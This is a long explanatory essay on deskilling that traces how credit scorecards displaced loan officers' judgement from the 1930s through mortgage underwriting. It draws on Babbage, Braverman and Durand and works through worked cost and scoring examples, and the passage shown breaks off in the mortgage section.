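# Deskilling in skilled professions: what credit scoring did to banking and what it suggests for legal work

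## What deskilling means

Deskilling is a fall in the skill that a job requires, because machines or lower-paid workers have taken over its expert parts. Writers on political economy described the process in the workshops of the Industrial Revolution, where owners broke crafts such as pin-making into small tasks that women and children did for a fraction of a craftsman's wage. Deskilling spread to office work in the twentieth century, and bank lending is among the best-documented cases. Loan officers, who take, assess or decide loan applications, once judged borrowers largely from experience and acquaintance. Over several decades, credit scores, which rank borrowers by their predicted chance of repaying, replaced much of that judgement. Lawyers have faced a similar prospect since software began to sort documents and draft text.

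### A job's skill and a person's skill

Much recent writing, especially about medicine, uses "deskilling" for something that happens to a person. In *AI as Teammate* (2026), a paper on medical training, de-skilling means that long reliance on AI weakens an ability a learner already had. *Deskilling dilemma* (El Tarhouny and Farghaly, 2026) starts from the skill that a task requires and moves in the next sentence to the erosion of a doctor's own reasoning, as though the two were the same. They need different names. Skill loss is the weakening of a person's own ability through lack of practice, whatever happens to the job. According to the medical literature summarised in *Ontological deskilling* (Germenis, 2026), doctors who delegate a task to a system lose the repetition and correction that maintained their ability.

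The most discussed evidence comes from colonoscopy. According to *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026), experienced doctors found adenomas (growths that can become cancerous) in 28.4% of unaided procedures before AI assistance became routine, and in 22.4% afterwards. Critics replied that patients in the two periods differed in ways that affect detection, that only nineteen doctors took part, and that detection of advanced lesions did not fall significantly. So the doctors may not have lost any skill. If they did, this is skill loss without deskilling, because the job still went to experienced specialists.

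The opposite is also possible. Suppose a bank replaces a loan officer with a clerk who is told to follow the credit score. The job now requires less skill, but the clerk has lost none, having never had the officer's skill. The former officer may still judge borrowers as well as ever but find nobody willing to pay for it.

Deskilling can lead to skill loss, because people stop practising what their job no longer requires. Crowston and Bolici (2025), in *Deskilling and upskilling with AI systems*, cite a company whose accountants relied on highly automated software until they could no longer carry out one accounting process without it, which caused disruption when the company moved to a less automated system. Beginners also risk never acquiring a skill, because a machine does the work through which they would have learned it. *Rethinking AI in clinical decision support* calls this never-skilling.

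### Babbage's principle

A task is a single piece of work, such as checking an income statement, and a job is a bundle of tasks. Decomposition means splitting an expert's work into tasks that different people or machines can do. In *The Economy of Machinery and Manufactures* (1832), the English mathematician Charles Babbage explained why this is profitable.

Adam Smith had credited the division of labour with making workers more dexterous, saving the time they lose in switching operations, and prompting the invention of machines. Babbage thought that Smith had missed the most important gain. A manufacturer who divides work into processes needing different degrees of skill or strength can buy exactly the amount of each that every process needs. If one worker makes the whole article, that worker must be skilled enough for the hardest operation, and the manufacturer pays for that skill all day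 long, including the hours spent on easy work. (Babbage later found that an Italian economist, Gioja, had made the same point in 1815.)

Babbage illustrated the principle with pin-making, Smith's example. In the English trade, ten people made the pins: four men, four women and two children. Their daily earnings ranged from 4½ pence for a boy to 72 pence (6 shillings) for the man who whitened the pins with tin. A pound of pins took them about seven and a half hours and cost just under 13 pence in labour. If the whitener had done all the work himself at the same speed, the labour would have cost 46 pence. Babbage called that three and three-quarter times as much, though his own figures give nearer 3.6. The best-paid operations took only about a seventeenth of the time, while fixing the heads, at 15 pence a day, took more than half.

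From this he concluded that separating out a process generally saves more when the process needs more skill and takes less time. If the expert part takes a share *s* of the hours, and a lower-paid worker does the rest for a fraction *r* of the expert's wage, the divided job costs *s* + (1 − *s*)*r* of what it cost before. This assumes that the lower-paid worker is as quick as the expert and that handing work over costs nothing.

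Babbage argued that the principle applied to mental work too. His example was a set of mathematical tables that the French government commissioned during the Revolution. The director, de Prony, realized that with three or four able helpers he could not finish them in his lifetime. Then he came across Smith's chapter on pins in a bookshop and decided to manufacture logarithms the same way. Five or six eminent mathematicians chose the formulas. Seven or eight people with good mathematics used the formulas to calculate starting numbers and checked the results. Between sixty and eighty others only added and subtracted. Nine-tenths of this last group knew no further arithmetic, and they usually made fewer mistakes than colleagues who knew more. Dividing the work this way avoided what Babbage elsewhere in the book described as the waste of using an accomplished mathematician for the lowest processes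 of arithmetic.

De Prony's scheme depended on codification, which means turning a judgement or an expert procedure into explicit rules or weights that someone without the expertise can apply. In a table of squares, for example, the entries run 1, 4, 9, 16, 25. The gaps between them are 3, 5, 7, 9, and each gap is 2 larger than the last. Anyone who knows this can extend the table by addition alone, without knowing what a square is. Babbage was trying to build a calculating engine, which he expected to replace all of de Prony's adders.

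### The same arithmetic in a bank

Decomposition and codification affect cost separately. Suppose a loan file takes an expert 10 hours at $40 an hour, or $400. The expert spends eight hours gathering payslips, bank statements and references, and two judging what they mean. The bank then hires a clerk at $20 an hour to do the gathering, which costs $160, and keeps the expert for the judging, which costs $80. The file now costs $240. Nobody works any faster, and the 40% saving comes entirely from no longer paying expert rates for clerical work.

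Next the bank introduces a scorecard, a table of points that turns facts about an applicant into a credit score, and uses it to decide nine files in ten. The clerk still gathers the papers for every file, at $160 each. The expert judges only one file in ten, at $80, which adds an average of $8 per file and brings the average cost to $168.

| Arrangement | Expert hours per 100 files | Clerk hours per 100 files | Average cost per file |
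| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Expert does everything | 1,000 | 0 | $400 |
| Clerk gathers, expert judges | 200 | 800 | $240 |
| Clerk gathers, scorecard settles nine in ten | 20 | 800 | $168 |

The example leaves out the cost of building the scorecard and of any bad loans it lets through. It also assumes that the tenth file takes the usual two hours, but the files a scorecard cannot settle are probably harder than most. If they took four hours each, the average would rise only to $176. Splitting the file saves more money than the scorecard does ($160 against $72), but the scorecard removes nine-tenths of the expert hours left after the split, which were the hours spent on judgement.

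### Braverman's thesis

Babbage saw all this as a matter of cost, but Harry Braverman argued in *Labor and Monopoly Capital* (1974) that it was also a matter of control. Braverman was a Marxist who had worked as a coppersmith and steelworker. In his account, an employer buys a worker's time but still has to get the work out of it. As long as only the worker knows how to do the job, the worker largely decides how, and how fast, it gets done. Managers therefore have a reason, besides saving on wages, to move the knowledge out of workers' heads and into the organisation.

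His main example was Frederick Taylor, the American engineer who founded "scientific management". A machinist at a lathe in the 1880s chose the speed, the depth of cut, the shape of the tool and much else by craft experience. Taylor identified twelve such variables and spent twenty-six years testing them, in between 30,000 and 50,000 trials. He reduced the results to a slide rule that gave the best combination for each step, and his machinists then had to work from instructions derived from it. Taylor wanted managers to collect what workers knew and reduce it to "rules, laws, and formulae", to take the planning out of the workshop, and to give each worker a written task at least a day ahead. He openly said that the system would reach its full potential only when "men who are of smaller calibre and attainments", and so cheaper, ran almost all the machines.

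Braverman called the result the separation of conception from execution, and he thought Babbage's principle eventually governed all work under capitalism, including office work. Some of his examples came from banks. One bank found encoding, which involved keying figures on a ten-key pad, so easy to teach that it lowered the job three grades and cut average base pay from $68 to $53 a week. Another installed electronic bookkeeping machines and went from 600 bookkeepers to 150 within eighteen months, while its data-processing staff grew to 122.

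Braverman's thesis challenged the prevailing view that new technology demanded ever more skill, and it drew heavy criticism. The main complaints, according to John Bellamy Foster's introduction to the 1998 edition of Braverman's book, were that it exaggerated deskilling, neglected the new skills that technology creates, and paid too little attention to workers' own struggles. Even a sympathetic restatement, *Labor, Capital, and Machine* (2026), grants that technology does not lead directly or inevitably to deskilling. Crowston and Bolici describe a paper mill where automation led to upskilling, a rise in the skill a job requires. Production workers there had each handled a single function, but they came to control more of the process and took over some of their managers' work. Economists have since built models of when to expect deskilling or upskilling.

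Braverman seems most convincing about what managers were trying to do, since he could quote their own manuals. He is less convincing about whether work across a whole economy lost more skill than it gained, which studies of single firms cannot settle. The motive he attributes to managers, control, is also hard to tell apart in practice from Babbage's, saving on wages. A scorecard saves wages and gives head office control over who gets a loan, so a bank's decision to adopt one does not show which it wanted.

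### Signs that a job has lost skill

Five kinds of evidence would count:

- Employers accept people with less schooling or experience than they used to.
- New staff need less training before they can do the job.
- Workers have less discretion, meaning fewer decisions that they can make without following a rule or asking permission.
- Pay falls relative to pay in other jobs.
- Cheaper staff do the same work, to the same standard, that expensive staff did before.

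Entry requirements are the easiest of these to look up and perhaps to misread. *Are Skill Requirements on the Rise* reports that 46% of British workers surveyed in 2024 said they would need a graduate-level qualification to get their current job, up from about one in five in 1986. Some of this increase surely reflects a rise in skill, but employers may also ask for degrees because they have become common and make a convenient filter. Braverman made this objection about high-school diplomas, citing a study of 125 branches of a New York bank in which the better-educated tellers had worse records on staff turnover and lost accounts. He preferred to measure skill by training time, contrasting craft apprenticeships of four to seven years with modern jobs that take days or weeks to learn.

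Pay also needs careful interpretation because wages move with inflation and the supply of workers, which is why they are compared with wages in other jobs. But deskilling can itself lower wages by increasing the supply of workers. Babbage noted that when a single operation is quick to learn, more parents put their children to it, and wages soon fall.

The most direct sign of deskilling is cheaper staff replacing skilled workers, and researchers can test for it. Crowston and Bolici describe a 2022 experiment in which Campero and colleagues asked programmers to reproduce a web page, half of them with help from an AI language model. They then gave the same task and the same help to 50 people who were not programmers, and 95% of them finished in about the time the professionals took. This establishes that one task had come to require less skill. A programmer's job includes many other tasks, and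 the job as a whole is deskilled only if employers reorganize the work and hire accordingly.

The number of jobs is not a substitute for any of these signs. In the invented bank, 100 files took 1,000 hours of work before the changes and 820 after, so total hours fell by 18% while expert hours fell by 98%. If cheaper processing then led the bank to handle five times as many files, total hours would rise to 4,100, and the bank would employ about four times as many people as at the start, nearly all of them clerks. If software had instead taken over the gathering and left the judging alone, the bank would need only 200 hours for its 100 files. Staff time would fall by four-fifths without any deskilling, because every remaining hour would call for an expert.

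Lending is a good reference case because its record runs from the first scoring experiments of the 1930s to the present. Researchers can also check the predictions of both loan officers and scorecards against whether borrowers repaid.

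## From the loan officer's judgement to the scorecard, 1930s to 1960s

In the 1930s, an American who wanted to borrow a few hundred dollars or buy a car on instalments had to satisfy a loan officer or, in a shop, a credit manager. In British bank branches, the manager decided. Most of the American loans were for less than $500, and more than half of the borrowers earned between $1,200 and $3,000 a year, according to Durand (1941). These figures come from *Scope and Purpose of the Study*, the opening chapter of his book on how to tell good instalment borrowers from bad ones. David Durand worked for the National Bureau of Economic Research, a private American research institute.

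### How a loan officer judged an applicant

The officer started from an application form and an interview. *Factors Affecting Credit Risk in Personal Lending* (Chapman, 1940) lists what American banks asked. Credit references, banking connections and charge accounts gave some evidence of honesty. Banks also asked about age, sex, marital status, number of dependants and time at the current address. Occupation, industry, years in the job, income, property and debts bore on the ability to pay. The officer then looked for false statements, consulted credit bureaus and previous creditors, and searched court records.

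Lenders looked for the "three Cs" of character, capacity and capital, or roughly the will to repay, the income to do it and the assets to fall back on. Later lists added collateral and economic conditions. The categories were loose. Durand (1941) points out in *Findings of Risk Factor Studies* that some lenders took "moral risk" to mean only integrity and respectability, while others included the ability to earn a living and handle money.

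*‘Lending by numbers’* (Marron, 2007) describes how credit staff in department stores also noted whether an applicant looked "shifty", "evasive", "seedy" or "flashy". They judged the reputation of the neighbourhood, asked local shopkeepers about the applicant's standing, and kept a written narrative on each customer. Such impressions are soft information, which is hard to record or pass on to someone who has not met the applicant. Lenders can record hard information, such as years in a job or missed payments, as numbers and pass it on without loss.

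Officers also followed rules of thumb. Probably every lender required a minimum income, which it could waive in special cases, and some refused anyone who had ever failed to pay a debt or had lied on the form. Chapman tabulated one big-city bank's reasons for refusing 1,713 applications. In 44% of cases the applicant's statement was weak, mostly because of low income, an unstable job or unsatisfactory co-signers. Another 22% of applicants had failed to mention existing loans, 17% had a poor record with the bank or with other lenders, and 8% had borrowed too much.

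When Durand's colleagues asked 126 bankers to rank the factors that mattered in a loan decision, apart from income, the bankers disagreed greatly. Durand gave five points for a first place, four for a second and so on, then scaled the totals so that job-related factors came to 100. On that scale, moral factors came to 162, financial ones to 103, personal ones such as age to 30, and the terms of the loan to 27. The most valued item was a stable job, at 71, ahead of past payment record at 63 and character and reputation at 59.

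This was simpler work than lending to companies. A business borrower had to supply a balance sheet and an income statement, from which the lender calculated a series of ratios. A personal loan was too small to justify the cost of such an investigation. Lenders assumed that applicants were good risks unless they found evidence otherwise, so the officer's job was to pick out the few bad ones. Some of the work was already becoming routine. In the 1920s and 1930s, Marron writes, department stores replaced their narrative records with standard files and codes, and mail-order firms such as Sears, which had once hired local attorneys to investigate customers, judged them by questionnaire instead.

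Some firms went further and gave points for occupation, marital status, race, income and neighbourhood, then lent to anyone whose total passed a threshold. The points codified loan officers' opinions, which the firms had not checked against repayment records. According to Kiviat (2019), the designers chose traits partly because they thought these indicated moral fibre.

### Durand's test of what lenders believed

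Durand checked such opinions against what borrowers had done. He obtained details of about 7,200 loans from 37 lenders, including banks, personal finance companies, and firms that financed cars and appliances. Bad loans were so rare that a random sample of 200 might contain only two or three, too few to study, so each lender supplied roughly as many bad loans as good ones. As a result, the samples could not be used to estimate how common bad loans were.

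Durand's *How Risks Can Be Studied* (1941) demonstrates the method on 100 good and 100 bad loans from a New England bank. In this sample, 45.5% of the good borrowers and 22% of the bad ones had been in their occupation for ten years or more. If the bank had refused everybody with less than ten years, it would have avoided 78% of its bad loans and lost 54.5% of its good ones. Durand called the difference, 23.5, the efficiency index. The index ranged from zero, for a fact that did not help to separate good borrowers from bad, to 100, for one that separated them perfectly.

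| Fact about the loan or borrower | Efficiency index, bank personal loans | Efficiency index, new-car loans |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Down payment as a share of the price | does not apply | 46 |
| Length of the loan | 4 | 36 |
| Borrower has a bank account | 23 | 25 |
| Years in occupation | 20 | 24 |
| Type of occupation | 19 | 18 |
| Borrower's income | 5 | 18 |

Lenders were right to value stable jobs, which went with repayment in 22 of Durand's 23 samples, but his data contradicted them on several other points. In a survey, 688 retailers had ranked a large down payment fifth of six factors, yet it was the best indicator he found. Bankers gave more weight to an applicant's debts than to assets, but owning a bank account was a better indicator than any debt. They had almost ignored time at the current address, which proved fairly useful. Women were better risks than men, which surprised several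 credit executives, who suspected that some other factor explained it. When Durand compared men and women within the same occupations, women still did better in the safer ones, though a third of his bank samples showed no such pattern.

Income was the biggest puzzle. In most samples of cash loans it had no relation to repayment at all.

He then combined several facts into one rating using discriminant analysis, a technique that the statistician R. A. Fisher had published in 1936 and used to distinguish varieties of iris by their measurements. The first formula reached an efficiency index of 31 on bank loans, against 23 for the best single fact. Compared with the whole sample, the ratio of bad loans to good ones was four times as high among borrowers with the lowest ratings and a fifth as high among those with the highest.

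Durand's *Summary of Findings* (1941) nevertheless plays down the formulae. They omitted character and past payment record, for which he had no data. The samples contained only people whom lenders had already approved, so a formula could help to weed out more applicants after the usual screening but could not replace that screening. Only trained mathematicians could follow the method.

He also doubted that better selection would pay. Durand's *Appraisal of Results* (1941) uses the example of a lender that spends 15% of its receipts on collecting debts and 60% on everything else, and keeps 25% as profit. Suppose a third of that 60% is overheads that remain when the lender refuses a loan. Turning away a group of borrowers then saves money only if collecting from them costs more than (25 + 15 + 20) / 15, or four times the average. Collecting from his worst group would also cost four times the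 average, if collection costs rose in line with bad loans. So even that group roughly broke even, and he concluded tentatively that the lenders were already careful enough. He thought many of them would prefer to trust their own judgement.

Most did. A modest gain was not worth a great deal of arithmetic by hand, and few bankers understood the mathematics.

### Fair, Isaac and the first commercial scorecards

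Computers made the arithmetic easier. Bill Fair, an engineer, and Earl Isaac, a mathematician, founded Fair, Isaac and Company in 1956. They worked from a San Francisco apartment with a borrowed computer and $400 each, according to FICO's own history, *From Credit Scoring to Cloud Analytics* (2015). The company profile *Fair, Isaac and Company* explains that the facts in a credit decision could combine in trillions of ways, and that Fair saw that statistical methods could make them manageable. The firm built its first scoring system in 1958 for American Investment, a finance company in St. Louis.

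Few other lenders were interested. The sociologist Akos Rona-Tas reports in *Credit assessment as formalized vaticination* that Fair and Isaac wrote to the 50 largest lenders in 1958 and received one reply. In the 1960s their customers were mainly retail chains such as Macy's and Bloomingdale's, which had computerised their stock and billing and so had usable customer records. Scoring did not become an important source of revenue for the company until the 1970s, when it spread through credit cards and later other lending.

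Poon's *Scorecards as Devices for Consumer Credit* (2007) describes early commercial scorecards as sheets of cardboard. Fair, Isaac collected samples of old applications from lenders' credit offices, hired housewives to process the data, and did the statistics on its computer. A clerk in the credit office only had to add up points. This largely met Durand's objection that only a mathematician could understand the method, because the clerk did not need to understand it. De Prony had divided the work on his mathematical tables in much the same way. Poon's dissertation on the firm, *What lenders see*, traces the scorecard to a closer precursor, the operations research that the American military had used in wartime.

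Meanwhile, academics ran their own trials on lenders' old loans. They scored each loan from its application form and counted the bad loans that a minimum score would have kept out. James Myers and Edward Forgy published one of these studies in 1963, paying more attention than Durand had to finances and past payment. According to Marron, the reductions in bad loans claimed in this work ranged from 7% to 24%.

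These comparisons between scorecards and credit managers were biased against the managers. Every bad loan in the files was a manager's mistake, but the files held no loans to show for a manager's correct refusals. The number of bad loans avoided also means little without the number of good customers lost. *Measuring Risk on Consumer Instalment Credit* came closer to a direct comparison by checking a bank's risk index against the criteria on which its interviewers rejected applicants. A proper test would have applied both methods to the same applicants under controlled conditions. Rona-Tas notes that as late as 1979, two writers often cited in favour of scoring admitted that nobody had published one.

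### How to build a scorecard

The lender first collects past loans that are old enough to have gone wrong, usually at least a year old. It then labels each one good or bad. Late payment is a matter of degree, so the label depends on where the lender draws the line. Chapman counted a loan as bad if the bank had taken legal action, collected from a co-signer, written the loan off, or waited 90 days or more for payment. Even under this definition, legal action or collection from a co-signer accounted for 96% of the bad loans at one bank and 6% at two others.

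Next, the lender chooses characteristics that it knows when a borrower applies and that differ between good and bad borrowers. Durand advised having at least 200 good loans and 200 bad ones, with at least 30 in every category.

Suppose a lender has 1,000 past loans, of which 900 were repaid and 100 defaulted, and looks at whether the borrowers owned their homes. The weight for each category is the natural logarithm of its share of the good loans divided by its share of the bad ones. Homeowners made up 500 of the 900 good loans (55.6%) and 25 of the 100 bad ones (25%), so their ratio is 2.22 and their weight is 0.80. Renters made up 44.4% of the good loans and 75% of the bad ones, so their ratio is 0.59 and their weight is −0.52. Because the weights are logarithms, a clerk can combine several facts by adding weights instead of multiplying odds.

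The lender then scales the weights and rounds them to whole numbers. If it wants every 20 points to double the odds of repayment, it multiplies each weight by 20 / ln 2, or about 28.9, before rounding.

| | Repaid | Defaulted | Odds of repayment | Weight | Points |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Homeowners | 500 | 25 | 20 to 1 | 0.80 | +23 |
| Renters | 400 | 75 | 5.3 to 1 | −0.52 | −15 |
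| All borrowers | 900 | 100 | 9 to 1 | 0 | 0 |

A scorecard also needs a starting score. If 600 points represent average odds of 9 to 1, a homeowner scores 623 and a renter 585.

The lender has to set a cut-off score, below which it refuses applications or sends them to a person for review. If it gains $200 on a good loan and loses $2,000 on a bad one, it breaks even when ten borrowers repay for each one who defaults, which corresponds to 603 points on this scale. Lending to everybody would earn 900 × $200 and lose 100 × $2,000, a net loss of $20,000. Lending only to homeowners would earn $100,000 and lose $50,000, a profit of $50,000, but it would turn away 400 renters who would have repaid.

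Adding a second characteristic allows some renters to pass. In Durand's bank samples, 44.6% of good borrowers and 21.5% of bad ones had a bank account. By the same method, having an account adds 21 points and not having one subtracts 10. A renter with an account now scores 606 and passes, while a renter without one scores 575 and fails. Homeowners pass either way. If the percentages held for the invented loans, accepting the renters with accounts would add about 178 good loans, 16 bad ones and $3,400 in profit.

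This calculation assumes that homeowners are no more likely than renters to have a bank account, both among good borrowers and among bad ones. They probably are more likely, so adding the points for home ownership and a bank account would count some of the same information twice. Statistical methods such as discriminant analysis or regression reduce this problem by computing all the weights together.

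Each lender must set its own cut-off score according to how much risk it will accept (Feldman 1997, *Credit scoring and small business loans*). A lender that wants more customers can lower the cut-off and take a smaller profit on each.

The break-even point also depends on when the lender decides. Suppose the $200 gain is net of the $50 spent investigating the applicant. Refusing the applicant does not recover the $50, so once it is spent, accepting a good borrower is $250 better than refusing, and accepting a bad one is $1,950 worse. The break-even odds therefore fall from 10:1 to 7.8:1. Durand noticed that these sunk costs make lenders more likely to accept applicants they have already investigated. A lender that scores the application form first can refuse before spending the money.

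### Overrides and monitoring

Most lenders let officers override the score, approving an applicant below the cut-off, perhaps because the form missed something, or refusing one above it. Rona-Tas cites three studies, published between 1977 and 1983, in which loans that officers approved against the score tended to turn out badly.

He does not find them convincing. They left out the applicants whom officers refused despite a passing score, and they compared the officers' choices with the average approved loan, when the fair comparison is with loans just above the cut-off. In the one-characteristic example, 4.8% of homeowners' loans go bad, compared with 15.8% of renters' loans. An officer who picks out a group of renters of whom only 8% default has halved the renters' default rate and made money for the lender, since there are 11.5 good loans for every bad one. But a study that compared these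 loans with the average approved loan would count them as mistakes, because 8% is worse than 4.8%.

Once a scorecard is in use, the lender compares actual repayments at each score with the predicted odds, and builds a new scorecard when the two drift apart. The drift starts early. Gayler (2006), in *Comment*, written from experience as a credit-scoring practitioner, explains that the oldest loans used to build a scorecard are often three years old when the lender starts using it. The scorecard may then stay in use for three years or longer, while the applicants, the economy and the lender's procedures change.

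### The people missing from the data

A lender has no repayment records for the people it refused, so a scorecard built on past loans describes only approved borrowers, although the lender will use it on everyone who applies. Chapman recognized in 1940 that such data could show whether lenders should have been stricter but not whether they should have been more lenient.

Suppose an officer had approved the 475 renters in the example out of 1,000 who applied. If three in ten of the 525 refused renters would have defaulted, the odds for all 1,000 were about 3.3 to 1, not the 5.3 to 1 in the files. A lender that dismissed the officer and relied on the scorecard would find renters riskier than their points suggested. If the refused renters were instead as reliable as the approved ones, the files would look the same, but the officer would have turned away about 440 good customers, whether from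 caution or from prejudice.

The gap also helps to explain Durand's puzzle about income. Lenders had already refused nearly everyone with too little income, and among the remaining borrowers it made little difference whether someone earned $1,500 or $4,000. Some credit men had another explanation, that most borrowers spent whatever they earned. Durand warned that a low efficiency index meant only that lenders would gain nothing by putting *more* emphasis on a factor. A statistician who dropped income from a scorecard because it didn't predict repayment among accepted borrowers would let in the people the old rule had kept out.

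Both Chapman and Durand proposed lending experimentally to people the lender would normally refuse and seeing who repaid. Durand also suggested watching a competitor that had already relaxed its standards. Experimental lending costs money because many of the loans will go bad. Rona-Tas adds that the people who apply to a lender known not to check will differ from those who apply to one that does, so the results may not carry over once checking resumes. Statisticians have proposed corrections, but he thinks none of them solves the problem.

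### What the scorecard kept and what it dropped

The scorecard codified the central part of the officer's judgement, weighing known facts against each other. It was more consistent than the officers had been, because applicants who gave the same answers received the same score. Officers had decided how much risk to take one applicant at a time, but managers could now set it for the whole firm with a single number. Statisticians took over choosing which facts counted.

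Durand thought that the facts on the form were probably unimportant in themselves. A bank account or ten years in one job mattered because it reflected prudence, the ability to earn a living and a regard for one's reputation. Scoring therefore replaced the loan officer's judgement of character with observable signs of it. The most useful sign, past payment record, was missing from Durand's formulae but later became hard information. Feldman describes scores that Fair, Isaac and the credit bureaus calculated entirely from credit bureau records.

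Scorecards also left out other things the officer had considered, such as a flashy suit, a shopkeeper's good word or the story in the customer's file. They left out the officer's sense of when a rule did not apply. Durand gave the examples of a worker who had changed jobs often because of promotions, and an applicant whose large down payment consisted of an overvalued old car. A scorecard rates the first applicant as unstable and the second as safe unless a person steps in. Refused applicants were also worse off in one respect, because an officer could explain in ordinary terms what had gone wrong, while a total of 585 points gave them much less to act on.

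It is hard to say whether lenders lost anything by dropping these impressions, some of which were surely prejudice. Supporters of scoring pointed to research in other fields, and Rona-Tas reports a review from 2000 of 136 studies that compared human judgement with mechanical prediction. Up to half of the studies favoured the mechanical method and at most one in seven favoured the humans. Only five concerned economics, and the mechanical method was ahead by more than a small margin in just two of those. Most of the evidence on lending came from Fair, Isaac, which sold scorecards.

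People still had to collect the facts, check them for lies and chase late payers, but a clerk with a scorecard could now finish applications that had once needed a loan officer.

### Why simple models lasted

Statisticians repeatedly proposed more sophisticated methods, but according to Gayler, lenders in 2006 were still mostly using simple regression models in which each fact adds or subtracts a fixed amount. Competition would have forced them to adopt anything clearly better.

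One reason is that default depends heavily on things nobody knows at the time of application, such as a later recession or how the lender will treat the borrower. This leaves little for a more sophisticated model to predict. Complicated models also tend to fit the details of old data, so they go out of date faster. Gayler gives the example of a decision tree, which sorts applicants through a series of branching questions. It may fit better than a simple weighted sum when it is built but do worse a few years later.

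The exact weights also matter little, an effect statisticians call the flat maximum. Suppose the lender in the example skips the logarithms and gives ten points for owning a home, ten for having a bank account, and minus ten for each one the applicant lacks. A homeowner with an account scores 20, a homeowner without one and a renter with one both score 0, and a renter without one scores −20. With a cut-off anywhere between −20 and 0, the lender makes the same four decisions as it did with the computed points.

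Since many sets of weights predict about equally well, the people who build scorecards can choose among them on other grounds. They prefer models that will hold up when the applicants change. They also prefer a graded score to a plain yes or no, because the lender can then move its cut-off to control how many people it refuses and how much work its staff have. Lenders must also justify each characteristic to their managers and under the law, and a fact that predicts repayment by itself is much easier to defend than one that helps only in combination with others.

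## The spread of scoring to mortgages and small businesses, 1970 to 2008

Banks began using scoring for credit cards in the 1970s, after retail chains had shown that it worked for store credit. It then spread to car loans and other consumer lending, and reached mortgages and small businesses only in the 1990s. American Banker's *Scoring puts up higher numbers* describes a time when probably every card issuer scored its applicants, while lenders in other fields still relied on credit reports, personal histories and "old-fashioned intuition".

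### Why cards came first

Building a scorecard requires many past loans that went bad. In American Banker's *Credit Scoring*, Latimer Asch, a manager at Fair, Isaac, put the ideal sample at 1,000 good loans, 1,000 bad loans and 1,000 refused applications. The firm could work with 500 or 600 bad loans, but lenders often could not supply even that many. If 3% of a lender's card accounts go bad, it must open about 33,000 accounts to get 1,000 bad ones. It would need about 333,000 mortgages if only 0.3% of those went bad.

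Card accounts are much alike, so most of the difference in risk comes from the borrower. The risk of a mortgage also depends on the house and the down payment, and the risk of a business loan depends on the business. Card lenders find out quickly whether they judged a borrower correctly, but a mortgage may take several years to go into default, by which time the applicants and the economy have changed.

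Scoring also saved the most, relative to the size of the loan, on small loans, where a wrong approval cost a few hundred dollars at worst. Suppose an officer's assessment costs $100. That is two years of income from a store account that earns $50 a year, but five weeks of income from a mortgage that earns $1,000 a year.

### The 1974 Act

The Equal Credit Opportunity Act of 1974 prohibited American lenders from discriminating by sex or marital status. Congress added race, religion, national origin and age, among other grounds, in 1976. Durand had found that women were better risks than men, but lenders could no longer give applicants points for being women.

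The regulation that implements the Act requires scoring systems to be "empirically derived, demonstrably and statistically sound", as quoted by the Competitive Enterprise Institute (2018), a free-market advocacy group. The developer has to compare samples of creditworthy and uncreditworthy applicants from a reasonably recent period, use accepted statistical methods, and recheck the system periodically. Any other method counts as judgement, including a points table based on what credit managers believe. The difference matters most for age. A system that meets the standard may use age as a predictor, provided it does not count old age against anyone, while a lender relying on judgement has much less freedom to consider it.

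The Act also entitles refused applicants to specific reasons, and a low score does not count as one. Lenders that used scoring had to report which facts had lowered the applicant's score.

On the whole, the law probably helped scoring spread, because a lender with a scorecard could show that it had applied the same criteria to everyone. But the law left open whether equal criteria are enough. A lender can apply the same criteria to two groups and still refuse far more people in one of them, if that group has shorter credit histories or smaller savings. Lawyers call this disparate impact, as distinct from disparate treatment, which means treating groups differently. They still argue about how far the Act covers disparate impact.

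### A score that any lender could buy

Until the late 1980s, a lender that wanted a scorecard usually needed its own data. The modern FICO score, on a scale from roughly 300 to 900, appeared in 1989. Fair, Isaac calculated it from credit bureau records, which cover borrowers' dealings with many lenders. A small bank with only twenty bad loans in its records could now buy a prediction based on other lenders' experience.

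Because the score did not depend on an application form, a lender could also score people who had never applied. Feldman points out that this made preapproved credit card offers possible, since the lender could pick out everyone above a certain score and write to them.

Credit scoring did not cover everybody. The Minneapolis Fed's *Credit scoring and the credit-underserved population* cites a Fair, Isaac estimate, published in 2006, that the company could not score 54 million American adults because 22 million had no credit history and 32 million had too little.

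### What scoring changed at one car lender

The general score was also too coarse for some lenders. *The Impact of Information Technology on Consumer Lending* (Einav, Jenkins and Levin, 2009) studies a company that sold used cars on credit to people with low incomes or poor credit records. Most of its applicants had FICO scores below 600, so the company built its own scorecard to tell them apart. About 35% of its loans defaulted within a year.

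Before scoring began in June 2001, dealership staff asked applicants about their income and debts, recorded little of it, and required a down payment of at least $600 from everyone. Afterwards the minimum depended on the score and rose to as much as $1,500 for the riskiest applicants, while safer ones could borrow more and buy better cars. Interest rates hardly varied because they were already close to the legal maximum. In the first year of scoring, 50.3% of borrowers in the safest third of applicants repaid in full, compared with 30.5% in the riskiest third.

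Profit rose by about $1,000 per loan, on an average loan of about $9,000. The gain came from lending more to safe applicants and from better repayment among risky ones, because the higher down payment deterred many of those most likely to default.

The study compares one year with another, without a control group, and the economy slowed in between. The result held when the researchers allowed for local unemployment and house prices, and it appeared at every dealership, so scoring probably explains most of the gain. It is less clear whether scoring replaced local managers' knowledge. Einav and colleagues' draft found that differences in profit between dealerships did not shrink, which suggests that good managers still had something to add. The published version, *The impact of credit scoring on consumer lending*, found that the differences did shrink, and suggested that scoring may have substituted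 for local information.

### Mortgages and the failure to copy underwriters

A mortgage underwriter in 1990 applied a set of limits, such as a maximum loan relative to the value of the house. The debt-to-income ratio, the share of the borrower's income that went to debt payments, was normally limited to 36%. Exceeding one limit by a wide margin was often enough to get an application rejected. Marginal cases took experience to judge, for example when a borrower had a high debt-to-income ratio but could make a large down payment.

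*Automated Underwriting* (Gates, Waldron and Zorn, 2003) traces the push for automation to the refinancing boom of 1992 and 1993, when mortgages took two months on average to close. Countrywide, a large lender short of qualified underwriters, built a system of rules by observing how its experts made decisions. The system's developers described underwriting as an art "taught from one generation of underwriters to the next".

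Several lenders also tried programs that copied underwriters' reasoning, but the approach was a dead end, according to Foote, Loewenstein and Willen (2019), in *Technological Innovation in Mortgage Underwriting and the Growth in Credit, 1985–2015*. The programs were fast and consistent, but by 1995 people in the industry doubted their accuracy. Nobody had established that the underwriters' reasoning was any good. Mortgage defaults are rare, so an underwriter who approves 500 loans a year, of which 1% eventually fail, has five failures a year to learn from and may never hear about them. That is very little evidence for working out how much extra down payment offsets a weak credit record.

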